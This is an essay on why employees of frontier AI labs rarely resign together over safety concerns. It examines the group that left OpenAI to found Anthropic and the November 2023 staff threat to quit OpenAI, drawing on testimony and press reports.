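# Why staff at frontier AI labs have rarely resigned together over safety

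## What a coordinated exit is, and what each explanation predicts

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For years, people at these companies have said publicly that the technology they build could end in catastrophe, and some have resigned over it. They have nearly always resigned one at a time rather than as a group, and people inside and outside the labs give quite different reasons for that.

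In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. Two colleagues who still worked there then confirmed part of what he had said (Fortune, 2026). One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. So at least three people partly agreed in public about the danger, and one of them left.

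### Exit and voice

The usual terms for such choices come from a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman. When an organisation gets worse, its members or customers can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for improvement, which he called voice. Loyalty, his third term, is the attachment that makes people slower to leave. Exit alerts managers that something is wrong but doesn't give them the reasons, as voice does. Critics of the book pointed out that leaving and speaking are separate decisions, so a person can do both, as Coxon did, or neither.

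Hirschman (1980), in a paper with the same title as his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, concluded that he had underrated voice. Complaining normally takes time and effort, and most people would rather someone else did it. But where the public interest is at stake, he argued, some people come to value protest for its own sake, so the effort becomes a benefit. In his examples, consumers stop buying food that tastes worse and avoid ugly cars, but they complain when the food or car is unsafe.

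Applied to the labs, this would mean that staff who worry about safety mostly stay and argue. But the comparison between shoppers and employees is weak, because a shopper loses almost nothing by changing brands, whereas an employee who quits loses a salary, and one who complains may lose it too.

The same paper gives a less flattering account of people who do nothing. Hirschman wrote that apparent apathy is often strong interest combined with the expectation that someone else will make the effort. Resigning in protest invites this because, if labs became more careful, everyone who fears the technology would benefit, including the people who stayed, but only those who left would have given up their jobs.

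### Three kinds of departure

In a one-by-one exit, employees resign for similar reasons but with no agreement between them. OpenAI in 2024 is the standard example. Fortune (2024) named eight people who left after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the heads of the company's team for controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May. Such exits can happen close together. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI noisily in one week of February 2026. Their reasons varied, and the article reports no agreement among them.

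In a coordinated exit, several employees resign together, or by agreement, and give a shared reason. Outsiders can seldom see the agreement, so any count of coordinated exits is a minimum. If two friends agree to quit but resign a week apart, for example, the public record will show two individual resignations.

A conditional resignation threat is a group's statement that its members will leave unless someone meets a named demand. In November 2023, for example, most of OpenAI's staff wrote that they would leave unless the board resigned. Signing a threat is less risky than resigning, because nobody has to leave if the employer gives way, and each person can see how many others have signed before taking any irreversible step. Hundreds of signatures are therefore weak evidence of how many signers would actually have left.

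*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal that outsiders posted to an online forum, would have each researcher promise to stop work on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees at each of the frontier labs promise the same. A website would verify each signer's employer, keep names secret until the numbers reached the threshold, and publish a running tally for each lab without naming the lab. Instead of resigning, signers could take leave, or turn up and refuse to do anything except safety work. The pledge depends on what colleagues do, whereas a resignation threat makes a demand of the employer. The design directly addresses the waiting that Hirschman described, since nobody has to act until enough others have committed. It remains a proposal, and according to its text, there is probably no risk-free way to check a work email address without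 the employer finding out.

### How rare joint resignation is in government

Counts of resignations by American federal officials offer a comparison. Clark (2022), in *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, found that more than one hundred officials resigned on principle during Donald Trump's first term. *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, by the Washington watchdog group CREW, counted 72 who did so publicly in the first months of his second term. Both numbers are small for a government with roughly two million civilian employees, and neither shows how many people left by agreement.

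Joint departures look rarer still. The Intercept (2017) described four young American diplomats who gave up their careers in protest during the Bosnian war, but they left one after another, in the order Kenney, Marshall Harris, Jon Western and Stephen Walker. The previous wave had come over the invasion of Cambodia, with one exception that the article calls unique. In October 1973 Attorney General Elliot Richardson resigned when President Nixon demanded the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating Watergate, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, lost his post over the same demand. A more recent case came close to a joint departure. In August 2025, senior officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, left after the government fired its director. According to a list kept by the campaign group Revolving Door Project, they included Debra Houry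 and Demetre Daskalakis, and the officials also objected to the health secretary's refusal to engage with the agency's experts.

By this measure the labs are not obviously unusual. People who resign on principle usually do it alone, in government as in AI. But a 1975 study by Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck of American protest resignations in the twentieth century, summarised by Davis (2017) in *Muslim Ban or Otherwise*, concluded that officials who protested publicly when they resigned would probably be ostracised. A lab researcher whom several companies want to hire has less reason to expect that, so the scarcity of joint exits is somewhat harder to explain at the labs than in Washington.

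### Why a joint departure could weigh more

Very few people know how to train a frontier model. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the best of them are in extremely short supply. This scarcity gives them great leverage over their employers. If one of them resigns, colleagues who know the same code and unpublished results can cover the gap and teach a successor, but if the whole team leaves, nobody remains to do either.

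A group also sends a clearer message. Managers can attribute one departure to exhaustion or a better offer, but that is difficult when a dozen people resign on the same day and give the same reason. A researcher who quietly moves to a rival lab may send no message at all. Hirschman noticed this with customers who switch between equally unsatisfactory suppliers. Each firm gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones, so no firm learns that anyone is unhappy.

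The boldest version of the argument, in Astral Codex Ten's blog post *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, is that a company will want to negotiate if a dozen top researchers threaten to walk out, whether or not the law requires it to. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that executives also have reason to listen because they fear their staff will decide the company is in the wrong, which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. Both are urging employees to act, and the blog post gives no example of a lab that backed down when a dozen researchers threatened to leave.

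The leverage may be limited. It belongs mainly to staff who make models more capable, but many of the people who have resigned over safety worked on safety, and a lab can keep training models without them. A commenter on the pledge proposal estimated that the labs he trusted least were two to five months behind the leader, so a long pause would need their staff to join. The leverage may also be temporary. Astral Codex Ten expects that AI systems able to improve themselves could start making the researchers obsolete as soon as next year, and so urges them to act soon.

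### Pay in shares

Like many young technology companies, the labs pay staff partly in shares. A new employee is promised shares and earns them gradually, on a schedule called vesting. In one common American pattern, an employee promised 4,800 shares over four years gets nothing during the first year, 1,200 shares at the end of it, and 100 a month after that. Someone who resigns after eighteen months keeps 1,800 and forfeits 3,000. Companies often grant more shares later, so a long-serving employee may still have unvested shares to lose. Curi mentions favourable vesting schedules among the perks of top researchers, which should weaken the financial reason to stay for the people whose departure would hurt the labs most.

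An employee with vested shares can be wealthy on paper and still unable to spend that wealth. A private company's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so the employee has to wait until the company goes public or arranges a tender offer, in which investors or the company itself buy shares from staff at a set price during a short window. The company usually decides who may sell and how much.

Vesting dates would spread departures out because they depend on when each person joined, so colleagues who all intend to leave would lose the least money by leaving on different days. A tender offer gives everyone the same date, so it may be followed by a cluster of resignations among people who never discussed leaving. Such a cluster would be evidence that money had held people back, but not that they had coordinated their exit.

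### Five explanations and their predictions

People who have written about the labs, or worked in them, offer five main explanations. Each implies something that the record could contradict.

- If staff hold divided beliefs about the risk, or about the remedy, then petitions should split them, with large numbers on each side.
- If equity holds people in place, departures should cluster after staff have had a chance to sell shares.
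- If rapid hiring diluted the mission-focused staff (those who joined mainly because of the company's stated aim of making advanced AI safe), their share should fall as headcount rises.
- If red lines are vague, clear breaches should produce more exits than unclear ones. A red line is an event or act, named in advance, after which a person or company says it will stop or leave.
- If staff think that staying does more good, the people who fear the risk most should still be at their desks.

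Divided beliefs are hard to measure. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*, relaying an Axios report with more than two dozen sources, described researchers and executives as divided over whether development of the most advanced models should continue. But disagreement between researchers and their managers wouldn't prevent a joint exit, and might even cause one. Divided beliefs would explain why joint exits are rare only if the researchers disagreed among themselves. Petitions give some indication of that, but an imperfect one, because signing is a much smaller sacrifice than quitting, and some people who agree with a petition won't sign it for fear of their employer.

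The equity explanation can account for why few people leave more easily than for why those who do leave go separately, because unvested shares should discourage single and joint exits alike. The only part of it that helps explain separate departures is that employees' shares vest on different dates.

A lab that grows tenfold may have more mission-focused staff even as they become a smaller share of its workforce. A large share of staff must sign a threat that the company cannot function without them, whereas twelve people are enough for a coordinated exit. Dilution through hiring would therefore explain the absence of mass threats over safety much better than the absence of small joint resignations.

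The government cases give the red-line explanation some support. Richardson had to either comply with a demand to dismiss a named man or refuse. The officials in CREW's count believed they had been asked to break the law or their oath of office. Lab researchers swear no oath, and the nearest equivalent is their company's safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. The company can leave room for judgement in the framework or rewrite it, so colleagues who would all resign over a breach may never agree that one has happened.

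The belief that staying does more good depends on replaceability, or how far someone else would do the same work if a person left. If a less careful researcher would take the job, or a less careful company would take the lead, resigning could make matters worse. Fortune reported that Anthropic, as a company, believes no rival will act as responsibly as it does. Hirschman found similar reasoning among American universities that owned shares in companies they disapproved of. *The Ethical Investor* (1971), by John Simon and colleagues, advised universities to sell only after other attempts to correct a serious wrong had failed, and warned that selling tends to involve one in "illusions about moral purity".

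Hubinger's decision to remain fits this explanation, but outsiders can't tell an employee who stays to do good from one who stays for the shares. It would help to know whether worried staff stay after selling their shares, and whether people who already fear the technology still take jobs at the labs.

The pledge proposal lists several of these obstacles, including lost income, doubt that a walkout would change anything, and the belief that one's own work is harmless. It adds dependence on work visas, which the five explanations leave out. By the estimate it cites, about two thirds of the top AI talent in the United States studied in other countries, and a researcher on an H-1B visa who loses a job has 60 days to find a new sponsor. Even if colleagues agreed on a reason and a date for resigning, some of them would risk losing their right to live in the country.

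## The group that left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, 2020–21

Staff at the labs have usually resigned alone. The main exception came early, when the labs were still small. In the last weeks of 2020, a group of OpenAI researchers and managers began leaving to start what became Anthropic. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, led them with his sister Daniela, its vice president of safety and policy.

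### Who left, and when

OpenAI's staff learned of Dario's departure at a meeting in December. On 29 December OpenAI (2020) announced it in *Organizational update from OpenAI* and said that he and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would probably involve less product development and more research. Jack Clark, who worked on policy, and Chris Olah, who led research into how models work internally, announced on Twitter that they were leaving too. In an online forum thread called *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, people added the names of Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann, and worked out from LinkedIn profiles that Daniela had left in December, Nicholas Joseph in January and Amanda Askell in February.

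The size of the group depends on how many of the later departures are counted. Daniela Amodei said in a Stanford business school interview, introduced by McDowell (2026), that seven people left at first and others followed soon afterwards. AI Business reported in *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) that the group was the two Amodeis and at least nine others. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, in a 2026 Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, put it at nearly a dozen besides the siblings.

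None of these accounts gives OpenAI's headcount at the end of 2020. Thirteen people would have been about a fifth of the 60 employees it had in 2017, but the lab had grown since then, so the real share was probably smaller. The group included the heads of research, of safety and policy, and of interpretability (Olah's field), so its loss mattered out of proportion to its size.

Other people left OpenAI around the same time without joining the group. Jacob Jackson left to work on his own project, and Paul Christiano, who led the alignment team, left separately. In January 2021 an outsider could hardly have told who belonged to the group. That became clear only once Anthropic existed and people could see who worked there.

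### Why they left

The parting was polite in public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thanked Dario and said he looked forward to working with the new project, and Dario told his colleagues that they all shared the goal of safe AI. Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round the next May, in *Anthropic raises $124 million to build more reliable, general AI systems*, without mentioning OpenAI.

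The founders became more critical of OpenAI as the years passed. In Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Dario said the group believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that AI models would keep improving, almost without limit, as developers gave them more computing power. They also believed more strongly that computing power wouldn't give the models good values, so developers would have to work on safety as well. He was blunter later, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said OpenAI's leaders accepted that larger models would be better, but he and his colleagues didn't feel those leaders were taking the consequences seriously. Fortune has also reported that the founders thought OpenAI put too much emphasis on commercial products. In a June 2026 Bloomberg interview covered by Business Today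 (2026), Dario talked about trust and asked why anyone would argue with a person whose vision they didn't share. Daniela prefers to say that the group was running towards something rather than away.

Hagey and Jin, who interviewed current and former employees of both companies, found quarrels over power and credit that went back years. In 2017 Elon Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, had co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever list each employee's contributions, and 10% to 20% of the staff lost their jobs. Dario Amodei thought this was needlessly cruel. He agreed to stay in 2018 after Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever wouldn't be in charge, then learned that Altman had told the two they could fire him if he did badly. Later the Amodeis kept Brockman off the language-model project, and Daniela offered to step down as its co-leader rather than let him join. Dario also felt that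 Altman played down his role in the lab's success.

In early 2020 Altman called the siblings into a conference room and accused them of plotting against him. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes a New Yorker article that drew on Dario's notes, which use the word "coup". The siblings brought in the executive Altman had cited as his source, and she denied saying anything of the kind. Altman remembers accusing them only of "political behavior".

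In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of *Empire of AI* (2025), Karen Hao connects the personal quarrel with the one over safety. Dario believed that AI might devastate civilisation. So when he thought Altman was telling people whatever would win their agreement, or hiding parts of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, he saw a danger to humanity where others might have seen ordinary office politics. If Hao is right, distrust of Altman was a safety reason, though her argument doesn't extend to the fights over Brockman's role or over who got credit.

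All the founders' explanations since 2021 come from people with a product to sell, who, according to Hagey and Jin, present Anthropic internally as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. A long memo that Dario wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI is better evidence. In it he divided AI companies into market companies, which try to do good by selling useful products, and public-good companies, which research safety and deal with the technology's dangers. He classed OpenAI as a market company and thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. He was already planning the new company by then, but the memo shows that commercial direction was part of the dispute at the time and not a reason he added later.

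### What made it possible

Anthropic's founders had close ties before they left OpenAI. Daniela Amodei said in the Stanford interview that she and Dario had both managed the other co-founders there. Brown and McCandlish had been roommates, and McCandlish had worked at Stanford with another founder, Jared Kaplan. Colleagues at OpenAI knew Dario's circle as "the pandas". People this close can ask each other privately whether they would leave, whereas a workforce of several hundred would need a petition to find out. Asking privately removes most of the waiting for someone else to go first that Hirschman described.

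The group also had the skills to build a frontier lab. In Anthropic's *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation, the founders recalled working together on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT, and on scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as it grows. Part of this work came out of OpenAI's safety team, because they hoped that good forecasts of AI progress would make people take its dangers seriously. So the people who worried about the technology were also among those who best knew how to make it more capable. A team that did only safety research could have resigned together just as easily, but it would have struggled to start a frontier lab.

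The group broadly agreed about the risk. Dario told Fortune in 2023 that there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of things going wrong. Many of OpenAI's safety staff, according to Hao, were early followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and ranks rogue AI among the gravest threats to humanity. But the group didn't all agree on what to do. One founder recalled not wanting to leave, doubting that the world would gain from more AI labs, and arguing for a long time that the group should set up a nonprofit for safety research instead. That founder went along partly out of trust in the Amodeis, so shared beliefs about the risk were evidently not enough to settle the decision.

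The group also had access to money. Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021, five months after the departures became public. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and the other investors included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz already funded research on AI safety through Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of a partnership with Holden Karnofsky, who was by then Daniela's husband and had sat on OpenAI's board. Few groups of unhappy employees have had such connections. The first members to leave resigned before Anthropic had announced any funding, although they may well have had private assurances.

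### Groups that left without a quarrel over safety

When OpenAI announced Dario's departure, it also named Mira Murati senior vice president of research, product and partnerships. She later became chief technology officer, left, and in February 2025 founded Thinking Machines Lab, which other former OpenAI staff joined. Its chief scientist, John Schulman, had left OpenAI for Anthropic the year before. By July 2025 the company had raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

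Murati's was an ordinary start-up departure rather than a protest over safety, yet people followed her much as they had followed the Amodeis. Both groups had a senior leader whom colleagues wanted to work for and investors willing to pay for expensive computing. Only one group had a grievance over safety, so that grievance can't be what makes it practical to leave together, though it may well determine who wants to go.

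A new employer removes several obstacles to resigning together. It pays salaries, and its shares can replace the ones people forfeit. Its founders can organise the departure, because they have an obvious reason to ask colleagues to resign by a certain date, which someone who merely feels uneasy doesn't have. People who fear that a less careful researcher would replace them can leave and still influence the technology. One of Anthropic's founders recalled feeling in 2020 that the group would reach a point of no return if it didn't act together soon. Most of OpenAI's staff also had an offer of jobs at Microsoft when they threatened to leave in November 2023.

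Researchers seem to leave together mainly when they have somewhere to go together. But the evidence is biased towards that conclusion. When a group leaves to start a company, the company's staff list shows that they acted jointly, whereas friends who quit together to travel or return to universities would leave no such record.

Staff can also leave separately when there is already a lab they want to join. In 2020, OpenAI staff who wanted a lab that put safety first had to create one together. From 2021 they could apply individually to Anthropic, which had around 40 people by the time it announced its second big funding round. Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, points out that press coverage of departures is mostly about moves between labs. His examples include Andrej Karpathy, who went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Dylan Scandinaro, who works on catastrophic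 risk and went from Anthropic to OpenAI. Anthropic's success may therefore be one reason why no other group has left a lab over safety to found a new one. Cost is probably another. Dario and his colleagues first measured the scaling trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and he told the Council on Foreign Relations that training costs were now heading towards billions. Thinking Machines raised about sixteen times as much as Anthropic had in its first round.

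### Another competitor

Critics object that the people who left over safety added a competitor to the race they feared. Romero mocks the sequence in which OpenAI's founders wanted to stop DeepMind winning, Anthropic's wanted to stop OpenAI, and xAI's wanted to stop Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said when he resigned that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global rivals than about safety. Hao argues that the two camps in the 2020 split had the same basic outlook, since both treated human-level AI as increasingly inevitable and wanted people like themselves to control it.

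The founders' answer is what they call a race to the top. If Anthropic sells well because its models are safe, competitors will copy the safety measures, as other carmakers copied one company's seat belts. One founder argued that a group that refused to build the technology would never prove that anyone could build it safely. Dario's evidence includes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and he says the other companies followed suit within a few months of its publication.

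He also says that Anthropic held back its first model, Claude, for about six months, partly to avoid starting a race. The delay seems to have cost the company sales, which is some evidence that the founders were sincere. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime and the race began anyway. The policy is better evidence that rivals copy Anthropic, though a competitor can publish a similar document without slowing down. No one can know how the years after 2020 would have gone if the Amodeis had stayed at OpenAI, which had begun selling access to its models before they left. The broader argument about whether careful people should join a race doesn't depend on this one case.

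### Whether it was a protest

The group that founded Anthropic left OpenAI together by agreement. Daniela Amodei led the negotiations with the lawyers over the terms of their departure, and the founders give broadly the same reason for leaving. Their exit is much harder to call a protest. They had argued inside OpenAI for years, but when they left they made no public complaint and did not ask the company to change anything.

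Towards the end of 2020, Altman went to Dario's house to ask him to stay. Dario said he would have to report directly to the board and that he couldn't work with Brockman. Both conditions were about who would hold power at OpenAI. He may have thought he needed that power to make the lab safer, but Hagey and Jin mention no demand about safety itself.

The departure put little visible pressure on OpenAI. Altman said that safety had never had a stronger place in OpenAI's research, and the company soon hired Jan Leike to lead its alignment team. Leike later resigned and joined Anthropic.

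## The November 2023 threat to leave OpenAI

In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign, and within two days they had most of what they wanted, including the return of Sam Altman as chief executive. The evidence that has come out since, much of it under oath, fits poorly with the way people often describe the episode, as a staff backing its boss against a board worried about safety. If that description were right, it would discourage anyone who hopes lab employees will act together over safety, because almost a whole lab would have acted together against the people raising the alarm.

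### Friday to Sunday

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, including the business that sold ChatGPT. By the autumn of 2023 the board had only six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked at the company. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology.

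In a sworn deposition in October 2025, partly online as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which became the case when several directors left. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo about Altman, which he sent as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak.

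On Friday 17 November, the four directors other than Altman and Brockman all voted to dismiss Altman, as Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement contained no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay in his job.

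Greg Brockman resigned the day the board fired Sam Altman. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) listed three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. According to the transcript of his deposition, Ilya Sutskever hadn't thought employees would "feel strongly either way" about the firing.

Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives and investors pressed the board to take Altman back. By Sutskever's account, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without him, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all humanity. Toner replied that it would be consistent. The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI, and Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call about it. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were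 much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

Microsoft, which had agreed to invest $13 billion in OpenAI, was making its own plans. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, described them in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit purpose. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported that by Saturday Nadella had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to house the OpenAI team. He didn't want its members to start their own company or be hired away by recruiters. According to Courthouse News, he also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from going to Google or Musk's xAI.

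On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate, but the talks failed. Murati had intended to rehire both men, but the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* reports that Sutskever told staff that night that Altman would definitely not return as chief executive. Dozens of employees said they were resigning. Late that evening Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team.

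### The letter

In a letter that appeared on Monday 20 November, staff accused the directors of being incapable of overseeing OpenAI. They demanded that the board reinstate Altman and Brockman, and that all the directors resign after appointing two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd". Taylor had been a chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Hurd was a former congressman who had previously sat on OpenAI's board. Otherwise, the signers wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft, which had assured them that it had positions for every OpenAI employee. They said they would do this "imminently".

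The phrase "may choose to resign" did not commit signatories to leaving, but the letter drew a large number of signatures. Early on Monday, Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reported nearly 500 names out of more than 700 employees, and Tech Monitor (2023) reported 505 out of 700. OpenAI had about 770 employees, so 505 was roughly two thirds of the staff. Maginative later counted 737. By the end of the day, 747 people had signed, or 97%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted that the Associated Press, which had a copy of the letter, couldn't confirm that every signature came from an employee.

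Senior managers signed the letter too. A Reuters report in The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI* named Murati, Sutskever and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, among those threatening to leave. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes the signers as writing that the leadership team had told the board that its resignation would be the most stabilising course, and had worked with the board "around the clock" on a solution. So in this case the staff and nearly all the senior managers were on the same side.

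Sutskever's signature was the strangest, because he sat on the board whose resignation he was demanding. He had voted to dismiss Altman on Friday and had told staff on Sunday that the decision was final. On Monday he apologised publicly and promised to do everything he could to reunite the company. At the 2026 trial, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026), he called his reversal a "Hail Mary" and said he had felt the company would otherwise be destroyed. He didn't withdraw what he had written about Altman, and told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AI.

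### The settlement

The remaining directors didn't give way on Monday. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that investors were still trying to get Altman back and that Microsoft, despite having just hired him, had signalled it wouldn't object.

By Wednesday 22 November the two sides had a deal that met the staff's main demand, Altman's return as chief executive. Brockman came back with him. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, Taylor became its chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined. But D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, kept his seat, Hurd didn't get one, and Altman and Brockman didn't get theirs back. Altman also accepted an investigation into his conduct. In March 2024 the investigators concluded that his behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

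Microsoft had some say in who replaced the old directors. In GeekWire's account of the trial, Nadella objected to two candidates because they had ties to Microsoft's competitors, and a third person, whom he had suggested, later got a seat. He said Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. He also testified that he had proposed mostly general business leaders because he didn't think safety was the challenge. Two of the directors who left, Toner and McCauley, had been on the board because they were independent of the company.

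The signers never had to carry out the threat, but Toner and Nadella took it seriously at the time. Nadella feared that staff would leave en masse, which he said would have been very bad for both companies. Toner testified that Nadella's offer of jobs "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman much more leverage.

### What the board had against Altman

The board's announcement was about candour and didn't mention a dispute over safety. Soon after he took the job, Shear publicly denied that the board had removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety, and said he had the board's support for turning OpenAI's models into products. But he hadn't taken part in the decision and had several hundred angry employees to calm down, so his denial is fairly weak evidence on its own.

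Toner gave a much longer account in May 2024. She said Altman had kept things from the board, including the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said two executives had told the board of psychological abuse. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that she said at the trial there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. This is compatible with what Shear said, because Altman's alleged deceptions included some about safety, but no single safety decision led to the vote.

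Another former director, Shivon Zilis, supported part of this. She testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication to the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She isn't a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

Sutskever's memo fits the same pattern. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Piedmont Exedra reported that he also accused him of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". One item dealt directly with safety procedure. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about whether another executive, Jason Kwon, thought GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, needed review by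 OpenAI's internal safety board before release.

That item looked weak when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about it. He had heard it from Murati and had never asked Kwon. He didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, and he admitted that in hindsight he hadn't known whether Altman was for or against a review. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". But Murati did have first-hand knowledge, and she has since testified about what seems to be the same episode. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported her saying that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a model to skip the safety board, and that she answered no when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth.

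Altman disputes the general picture. He told the court he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. When Musk's lawyer put the directors' accusations to Altman, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of them (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it didn't settle the question.

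The dispute was also a struggle over power. Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023, a month before the vote. Sutskever complained in the memo that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run, and Pachocki then resigned in support of Altman. In the memo he also faulted Altman's conduct in the quarrel that preceded Anthropic, when Altman neither accepted nor rejected Dario Amodei's demands to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever told the lawyers that Altman should have rejected the demands. Sutskever and the Amodeis had been on opposite sides of that quarrel, but they came to a similar view of Altman's honesty.

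The common description of the board as safety-motivated is about half right. The directors complained that they couldn't trust what Altman told them. Safety was one of the subjects he had allegedly misled people about, and it was probably the reason some directors thought his honesty mattered so much, much as Karen Hao argued about Dario Amodei in 2020. Toner's remark about the mission suggests that she, at least, would have accepted losing the company for the sake of the mission. The talks with Anthropic are similar evidence, although directors who had just lost their chief executive and were losing their staff might have considered any competent buyer.

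The other half of the description, that the staff chose Altman over safety, is harder to defend. The board never gave employees its evidence about the safety review, so they had no such evidence to reject. The signers included Murati, who had supplied most or all of the memo's screenshots, and Sutskever, who had written the memo and was helping to lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI. At the trial, he still described that work as the most important for the long term. Only 23 people didn't sign, so a large bloc of safety researchers can't have held out. The petition was about whether Altman should return, so it doesn't show how many signers feared the technology.

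### Why people signed

No one has published a survey of the signers, and the senior people who have testified are not typical of the rest. The available evidence is their testimony, the timing of events and the incentives employees faced.

Outsiders most often cite money as the motive for the threat. In November 2023 OpenAI was arranging a tender offer, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued the company at about $86 billion. The Information reported that Altman's dismissal had put the sale at risk, and later that it would go ahead after his return. The evidence for this motive is circumstantial but strong. Employees with vested shares were about to get a chance to sell, and a company with no staff would have been worth very little. Newer employees had less to sell, but the value of their unvested shares also depended on OpenAI's survival. The independent directors held no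 shares, which OpenAI had presented as a virtue.

One difficulty is that the employees were threatening to give up those same shares. The threat makes financial sense only if they expected the board to give in or Microsoft to compensate them. Expecting compensation isn't far-fetched. Nadella testified that bringing over Altman and his team could have cost Microsoft nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar, though employees reading the letter on Monday had been assured only of a job. Someone who cared only about money could have signed because it made Altman's return more likely without giving up anything that day.

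Sutskever was the only signer questioned about this under oath, in the public part of his testimony. He said that on the Saturday after the vote he hadn't been concerned about losing his equity. His lawyer wouldn't let him say what it was worth then. By May 2026, according to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*, he valued it at about $7 billion. That gives him an interest in OpenAI's reputation, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. His denial may still be true, since he knew what he owned when he opposed Altman.

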